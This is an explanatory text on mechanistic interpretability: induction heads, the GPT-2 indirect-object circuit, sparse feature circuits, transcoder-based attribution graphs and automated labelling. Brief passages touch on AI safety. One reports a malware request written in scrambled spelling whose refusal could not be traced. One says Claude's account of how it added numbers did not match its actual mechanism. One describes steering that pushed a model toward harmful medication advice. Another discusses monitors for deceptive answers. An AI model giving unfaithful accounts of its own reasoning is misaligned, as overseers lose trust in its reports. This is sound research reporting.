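The head that produces the prediction is called an *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and it raises the score of whichever token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from knowing which words usually go together.

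On the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the steps are:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now contains the information that the token before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" compares the current token with what earlier positions contain about their predecessors. The best match is at "sat".
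3. The induction head copies "sat" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

The induction head attends to "sat" because of the connection between the heads. A researcher who studied only the induction head would see no reason for this, since "sat" has nothing in common with "cat".

This account also has consequences that researchers can test. It requires two attention layers, so a model with one layer should not be able to do it. Olsson and colleagues found that models with two or more layers go through a short period early in training when induction heads form and the models get much better at using earlier text. One-layer models don't. On its own this is weak evidence, since one-layer models differ from deeper ones in all sorts of ways. So the researchers altered the architecture. A head computes how strongly to draw on position $j$ from a vector called the key, $k_j$,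 and they let each head mix in the key of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job without needing a second layer. If the circuit is the right explanation, one-layer models should now show the improvement too. They did, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than before. I find it hard to see how a feature list could have suggested that experiment.

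In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the models' ability to predict late tokens better than early ones, which is how the researchers measured learning from context. They ablated single heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models. For large models they had only correlations, and they hypothesized that induction heads account for most learning from context there. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they also found heads that passed the random-token test but had other functions too. One helped translate between English, French and German, and another matched lines of text by category, such as a month followed by an animal. So the steps above explain what these heads do on repeated text, but not everything they do.

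### The circuit that picks "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave a much larger example later in 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", which the model scores above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences.

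Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven types. Most of the work happens in three stages:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. *Induction heads*, which depend on *previous-token heads*, arrive at the same information by another route. These three types have nine heads between them.
2. At the last token, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information from the second "John". Their output makes the next heads attend less to "John".
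3. Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two *negative name movers* instead lower the score of "Mary", which may make the model less confident when it is wrong. The remaining eight heads are *backup name movers*, which do little unless the main name movers are disabled.

The researchers found these connections with *path patching*. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the network, while path patching replaces it only along chosen routes and so tests connections between components. The researchers replaced what the S-inhibition heads sent to the name movers with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

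The researchers could also work out what passes along the edges. The S-inhibition heads transmit both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, but the position matters more. Giving the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs the wrong position reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. In programming terms, the heads mostly pass a pointer to "John" rather than a copy of the name.

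Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

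The backup heads are a reason to be cautious about the premise that a circuit tells you what would happen if a step changed. A circuit without them would describe the normal run well but wrongly predict that ablating all three name movers ruins the answer. The preference for "Mary" actually fell by only 5%. The full circuit kept 87% of the preference on its own, but harder tests still exposed gaps in it, and it leaves the MLP layers almost entirely unexplained.

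### Circuits with features as nodes

The main objection to using circuits as the unit is that circuits can't replace features, because circuits connect features. The forum question *What is a circuit?* describes two ways of understanding the term. A circuit could be a part of the network that carries out a specific computation, or a sequence of operations on features, with the features as primitives. If the second definition is right, an argument for circuits is also an argument for features.

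The early circuits show that the objection is too strong, because their nodes are attention heads, and researchers found them without a dictionary of features. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a coarser notion of a circuit than the one in *Zoom In*, where the nodes are features. But their explanation would make little sense without the repeated name and its position, which are features in the broad sense of properties the network represents. A circuit therefore needs some account of what its parts pass to each other, but not necessarily a catalogue of features.

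Attention heads often do several jobs, so smaller nodes might give clearer circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from dictionary entries in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They kept the dictionaries' reconstruction errors in the circuit as extra *error nodes*.

A model has far too many features to patch one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects. The simplest estimate, similar to the one Templeton and colleagues used for "Sacramento", multiplies the change in a node's activation, $a$, by the slope of the output measure, $m$. This estimate can be badly wrong when $m$ doesn't change linearly with $a$. Suppose $m$ is zero until $a$ reaches 1 and then rises one for one. Patching $a$ from 0 to 3 raises $m$ by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged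 the slope over ten points along the way. In this example, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$.

For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, they multiplied the slope of the output with respect to $d$, the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$, and the change in $u$:

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

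In the toy networks, with $A$ upstream, $B$ downstream and $A$ set to zero, the edge score is $2 \times 1 \times (-x) = -2x$ when the output is $2B$, and $0 \times 1 \times (-x) = 0$ when it is $2A$. The scores differ even though the two networks have the same activations. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges with scores above a threshold.

They tested the method on agreement between subjects and verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" and not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because a single error node can contain a great deal of unexplained information, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers also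 annotated a circuit for this kind of sentence by hand. It had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of performance, but it is readable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the managers begins or ends, and together they carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

Another of their examples shows more directly what connections add. When "A" appears again in a text that contained "A3", the model predicts "4". One feature detects the repeated "A" and copies information from the "3", much as an induction head would. A second feature promotes the next item in a sequence. Neither feature alone produces "4", and someone who knew only that both were active could not be sure whether to expect "3" or "4".

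### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues then used their circuits to repair a classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse female, so a classifier that relied on gender would do as well in training as one that relied on profession. As in the toy example, the two features match on every input, and the output may depend on either.

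In their method, called SHIFT, the researchers first found the features with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy, which gave them a circuit of 67 features. They read texts that activated each feature, looked at the tokens it affected, and judged whether it was relevant to the task. They then ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier on the same biased data. They used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors in any step.

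They tested the result on equal numbers of all four groups. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy for whichever group did worst.

| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
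| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender. SHIFT nearly eliminated this reliance on gender, and with retraining the classifier came close to matching one trained on balanced data. The researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than with SHIFT.

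This is good evidence that features make better nodes than neurons for this purpose, in this model. Whether it supports circuits is less clear, because the people doing the judging removed features rather than edges, and their shortlist depended only on each feature's effect on the classifier. They did not need to know which features influenced which others. SHIFT supports something between a catalogue and a full circuit, namely a list of features with a measurement of how much the output depends on each.

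Caution is also warranted because the model is tiny and the test covered one pair of professions. The researchers had planted the gender bias themselves, so it's hard to say how well someone who didn't know what to look for would have done.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. If features are defined as having causal effects, and circuits are defined as having features as nodes, the two sides can describe the same diagram but call it different things. Marks and colleagues' circuits would satisfy both definitions.

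But people also disagree about whether features or circuits are harder to find. Those who put features first expect circuits to be fairly easy to find once dictionaries are good enough. Marks and colleagues noticed that better dictionaries left a smaller share of the effect in error nodes, which offers some support for this view. Smith's idea of tacit representation counts against it, because a better dictionary can't supply a node for something the network never represents separately.

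The two sides also want explanations for different purposes. The toy networks show that an engineer can't use a feature list to predict what removing a feature will do, however good the labels are. This may not matter for monitoring. Google DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly without anyone knowing the mechanism. Circuits also take a lot of work to find, and Barez and colleagues note that most current methods find the computation behind one particular token. A deceptive answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and a feature-based monitor can check every one.

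## How the trace of a single prompt is built

Marks and colleagues had to estimate the edges in their circuits because the nonlinear neurons of the MLP layers lay between features. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, replaces those neurons with learned parts. On a given prompt, these parts affect each other linearly, so researchers can calculate the edges exactly. But the edges describe the replacement model directly and the original model only indirectly.

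### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it is given, so its features describe what is present at one point in the network, but not what the next MLP does with it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that this makes circuits hard to find because a typical autoencoder feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Working out how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it requires accounting for all of those neurons.

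A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, which an autoencoder can't do. It makes this prediction using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads along one direction in the residual stream (its encoder vector) and adds another vector to the stream (its decoder vector).

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. Anthropic used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

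$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers alone. The prediction for the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

For example, the prediction for layer 5 adds up what the features of layers 1 to 5 write there. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

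$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\right).$$

The first term penalizes any difference from the MLP's true output, $y^\ell$. The second term penalizes feature activity, much like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, but it uses tanh, which levels off at 1. A very strong feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

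Writing to many layers shortens the chains that a researcher has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features that all passed along the same information. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features at layer 1. Over the whole graph for this prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. But in the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

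The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. The researchers estimated that training a smaller one for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on a single H100 chip, and one for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. Each transcoder only has to be trained once, since it works for every prompt.

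### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers and runs on any text. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

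To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* with two corrections. First, they run the original model on the prompt, record how strongly each attention head draws on each position and the numbers by which the model rescales its residual stream, and hold these values fixed. Second, at every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the corrections guarantee it and the original may reach the same values by different steps.

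The added differences appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. Usually they are a minor problem, but sometimes they hide everything of interest. One test prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

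### What an edge measures

The other nodes in the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a virtual weight. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads. A route may run straight along the residual stream or pass through attention heads.

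Take a "say Austin" feature at the last token of the Dallas prompt. (The numbers here are invented.) It reads along the direction $(1, 2)$ and has a threshold of 3. Two features feed it:

- A "Texas" feature at the position of "Dallas" has activation 4 and writes $(1,\ 0.5)$. A head at the last token gives that position an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged. The virtual weight is $0.5 \times (1\times 1 + 0.5\times 2) = 1$, and the edge is $4 \times 1 = 4$.
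- A "say a capital" feature at the last token has activation 2 and writes $(0.5,\ 0)$ straight into the stream. The virtual weight is $0.5\times 1 + 0\times 2 = 0.5$, and the edge is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

The edges add up to 5, which is the target's *pre-activation*, its value before the threshold. In general, leaving constants aside,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

The input to a target can be split into contributions from each source because the residual stream is a sum. With attention fixed, each head applies the same linear map to whatever it copies, and rescaling becomes division by a constant. The stream at the target's position is then a sum of one vector from each source. Measuring that sum along the target's direction gives the same number as measuring each vector separately and adding the results.

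An edge measures the source's share of the target's input. Because the threshold is still nonlinear, that share can differ a lot from what the target would lose if the source were removed. The threshold is the only nonlinear step left. In the example, "Texas" supplies 80% of the input to "say Austin", but removing it lowers the pre-activation to 1, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely. If "say a capital" is removed instead, the pre-activation is 4 and the feature stays on.

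### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the edge into "say Austin" from "Texas" gets 0.8 and the one from "say a capital" gets 0.2. If "say Austin" accounts for half the input to the "Austin" output, the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

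A node may influence the output through many paths of different lengths. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three, and so on. The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keep those at the top of the ranking that together account for 80% of it. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep 98%. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

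The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% and then 70% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and then 27. Its *completeness*, roughly the share of its nodes' inputs that it still accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. Other papers have adopted the same defaults, including *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator.

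Pruning also can't bring back inactive features, which sometimes matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features, although their inactivity is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing this question with one about a made-up person, "Michael Batkin".

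### An acronym

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into *supernodes* and draw a simpler diagram. Names in quotation marks below refer to these groups. To test a diagram, researchers change the features in one group in the original model and see how the other groups and the output change. They often set features to the negative of their normal value, because setting them to zero has too little effect. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

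In the first case, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Along separate paths, features for "Digital" promote features for saying D as the first letter of the completion, features for "Analytics" promote those for saying A as the second, and features for "Group" promote those for saying G as the third. These feed into a "say DAG" feature, some through an intermediate "say DA_" feature. Other features mark that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

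When the researchers suppressed each word's features, the matching letter features weakened, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". They also used the graph to predict where in the network these effects would occur. "Analytics" acts on the answer through features in layer 13 and later, so changes to it should have their full effect only if the researchers let the MLP outputs change from layer 13 onward, which allows those features to respond.

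A feature list for this prompt would contain the three words and the letters, but it wouldn't match words to letters or show that D and A combine before G joins them. Anyone who can read the labels could guess most of this, so the graph's main advantage here is that it makes the guess testable.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Dallas prompt is less obvious, because there are at least two ways to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model might find the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin". A list containing "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin" fits both, because the model could easily represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas" without using that representation to answer.

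In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so the model reaches its answer partly through that intermediate step and partly without it. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas".

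The swap experiment tests the middle step more directly. The researchers traced the same question about Oakland and found "California" features where the Dallas graph had "Texas" features. They then ran the Dallas prompt again with "Texas" suppressed and "California" switched on, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

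In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) got the same result with Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. Both changes push the features far from their normal values, so the same caution applies as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

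Templeton and colleagues' measurements had shown that the answer "Sacramento" depended on the California feature, but not that one feature produced another. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" shows that the first feature helped produce the second.

### 36 + 59

For addition, the graph showed something that few people would have guessed. *Circuit Tracing* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The model doesn't add the ones, carry and then add the tens. It computes two things side by side:

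- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes, which feeds "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for exactly that pair of endings, which feeds "the sum ends in 5".

The answer is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95. The features in the middle of each path each respond to a particular combination of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.

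The researchers tested whether the paths were separate. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened but the rough-size path barely changed, and the model answered 98, with only the last digit wrong. When they suppressed the rough-size inputs instead, the last-digit path was unaffected. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92.

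There is also a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Suppose one feature could detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its pre-activation would be $p(x) + q(y)$, a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. But

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6 rather than 5. A general feature for a sum therefore needs at least one intermediate step.

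A list of features from this prompt would be confusing because it would include "the sum is near 92", which looks like a mistake, without showing that this feature combines with one for the last digit. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer "95" in that conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before. Claude had probably learned the schoolbook explanation from people's explanations of their own sums.

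The same features can also play different roles on different prompts. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with "27", features for 4 + 5 still push towards the answer "9". But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the two groups together lead to features that represent 9 as an intermediate result. Someone who knew only that the 4 + 5 features were active would wrongly expect the model to answer "9".

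### Why a head attends where it does

In the worked example, a head gave the position of "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and the calculation took that number as given. All the 2025 graphs treat attention weights this way, so they account for the information a head moves but not for why it attends to one position rather than another. *Circuit Tracing* concedes that this makes them "essentially useless" for many prompts.

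One example is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which in effect explains only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads explained this kind of repetition better. A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended had the same problem. The graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picks out 1945.

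Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap that July. A head scores a pair of positions with the formula

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query) and $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might draw on (the key). A feature dictionary rewrites each of these as a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ at the query and $b_j$ at the key. Multiplying out gives

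$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms from constants and errors}.$$

Each term is the effect of one pair of features. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative number in the brackets would lower the score.

The researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. This is difficult when the two features are many layers apart. With 20 heads in each layer, a route has 21 options at every layer (any of the heads, or none), and over three layers that makes 9,261 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by going back to sparse autoencoders, with one on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The share of an edge that head $h$ carries is then

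$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two features' vectors, $O_h V_h$ is the linear map the head applies to what it copies, and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The disadvantage is that edges now pass through the MLPs' nonlinear neurons again, so they are no longer exact and may hold only very near the prompt in question.

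On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant attention heads responded partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had linked "Sally" to the title before it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the later heads' input at "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested typical names for aunts. So the two-step mechanism from 2022 was present, but the later heads also responded to the kind of word at that position.

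For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at the correct option. Moving those features to option A or C changed Claude's answer. The researchers could only partly explain how the "correct answer" features became active on 1945, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

Their most surprising case was the question of whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Whether the question said yellow or red, similar features on "banana" fed the next step, but different heads carried them. Banana and yellow together raised the attention scores of the heads that led to "Yes" and lowered those of the heads that led to "No". Banana and red did the opposite. Suppressing a yellow feature and adding a red one in the heads' query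 input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. Neither a list of the features on "banana" nor the original kind of graph would explain how the model answers, because neither shows how pairs of features affect attention.

Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all the positions, so more attention to one means less for the others. A full explanation of why a head attended to one word may therefore have to include why it ignored the others, and researchers still have to look for that by hand.

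### Labelling by hand

The calculations produce a graph of numbered features, which people then have to label and group. Birardi (2025) estimates in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

Grouping features takes time and judgement. In the acronym graph, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations. They belonged together because only the first letter mattered for this prompt, though their differences might matter on another. The Anthropic researchers tried to cluster features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no single method could produce all the groups they needed. Leaving features ungrouped isn't practical either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. The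 apparent "say 'during'" step is a collection of narrower features, and different ones are active each time.

Labels can also be wrong. In the addition case, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had made many mistakes when working only from ordinary texts. For instance, they had taken the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". Features related to refusals or deception have no such set of right answers to check against. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications, though they settled the labels and groups before they ran the interventions.

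Free tools have made the earlier steps easy, so labelling now takes up a larger share of the work. Hanna and colleagues still call labelling and grouping "highly manual". Their circuit-tracer library needs only a model, its transcoders and one prompt to calculate, prune and display the graph, and it can also run interventions. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. On Neuronpedia, anyone can trace two small models without writing code. Groups outside Anthropic have used the method too. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a mechanism researchers already knew.

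### Automating the labels

Birardi has a language model write variations on the original prompt, records how each feature responds to them, and uses fixed rules to sort the features into groups. For example, a feature that keeps responding to the same word across the variations is classed as representing that word. On five prompts, the resulting smaller graphs scored 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs. The share of influence that ran from input to output entirely through the chosen features fell further, from 0.70 to 0.54. Birardi didn't test the groups with interventions, and the English rules failed on a French prompt.

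Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons by what they do in the network. For each neuron, they calculate how much of its activation comes from each word of the prompt and how much it contributes to each possible next token. Neurons with similar profiles form a cluster. One language model describes the cluster, and another scores the description by trying to predict the cluster's profile from it. The neurons come from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, but the approach also works with transcoder features.

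On a hand-made set of groups for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because the researchers kept the best of 20 for each group. The clusters also passed tests that don't depend on descriptions. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53% and raised that of "Oklahoma", the first word of another state capital, to 22%.

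The next test used a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Suppressing a cluster of 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, although a fifth of the replies then made little sense. Doubling the activity of a cluster that responded to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint raised the rate from 28% to 90%. This is better evidence for automatic labelling than another prompt about capital cities would be, because nobody had already worked out the explanation by hand.

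The simplest approach so far seems to work surprisingly well. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. Annotating a small graph costs about five cents, and a larger one about 60 cents. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, the method missed features that were in the graph, and in the last, the pruned graph didn't contain any.

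Those questions were a fairly easy test. The model had instructions to keep intermediate steps in the reasoning, with neighbouring states listed as something worth keeping. On arithmetic, where the important differences are between features like "ends in 6" and "near 36", the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The method also ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position. It sorts a list of features into groups, and someone draws the graph's connections between the groups only afterward.

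When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can look for mechanisms nobody had thought of. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. They thought two were worth reporting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may mean that the model was already preparing the rest of the name, but the researchers didn't intervene on them to test this.

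## Neurons and weights as the parts of a circuit

ADAG builds its clusters from the model's own neurons. Researchers had adopted feature dictionaries to avoid polysemantic neurons, but a dictionary only approximates the network. Some researchers therefore still explain outputs with circuits but build them from neurons or pieces of the weights, which are already part of the network.

### Circuits made of neurons

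In Marks and colleagues' tests on subject-verb agreement, neuron circuits were far larger than feature circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made two changes that closed this gap on the same benchmark, using a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The first was what they counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. These coordinates are axes of the residual stream and play no special role in the computation. One neuron can write to thousands of them at once, so a circuit may need many coordinates to represent one neuron's effect. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before $W_2$, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

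The second was how they estimated each neuron's effect. Marks and colleagues had averaged a slope over ten points. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one calculation and, like an attribution graph, treats every nonlinear step as linear on the given prompt. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number $z$ by the fraction $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 2$, the fraction is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying $z$ by the slope at that point gives 2.18, which is too high, while RelP holds the fraction at 0.88 and gives exactly 1.76. Where the network multiplies two numbers together, RelP assigns half the product to each, so the contributions still add up.

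They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested them in the original model on 40 new pairs. The score for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ is that preference when every neuron outside the circuit has its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when all of them do. Ideally the circuit alone scores 1 and the model without the circuit scores 0. About 200 neurons came close to both, out of more than 450,000 in the model. This was as good as the circuits they built from sparse autoencoder features, though they didn't test transcoders on this benchmark.

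The connections were less compact. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get a score above 0.8. That is too many for anyone to read one by one, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Tracing found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

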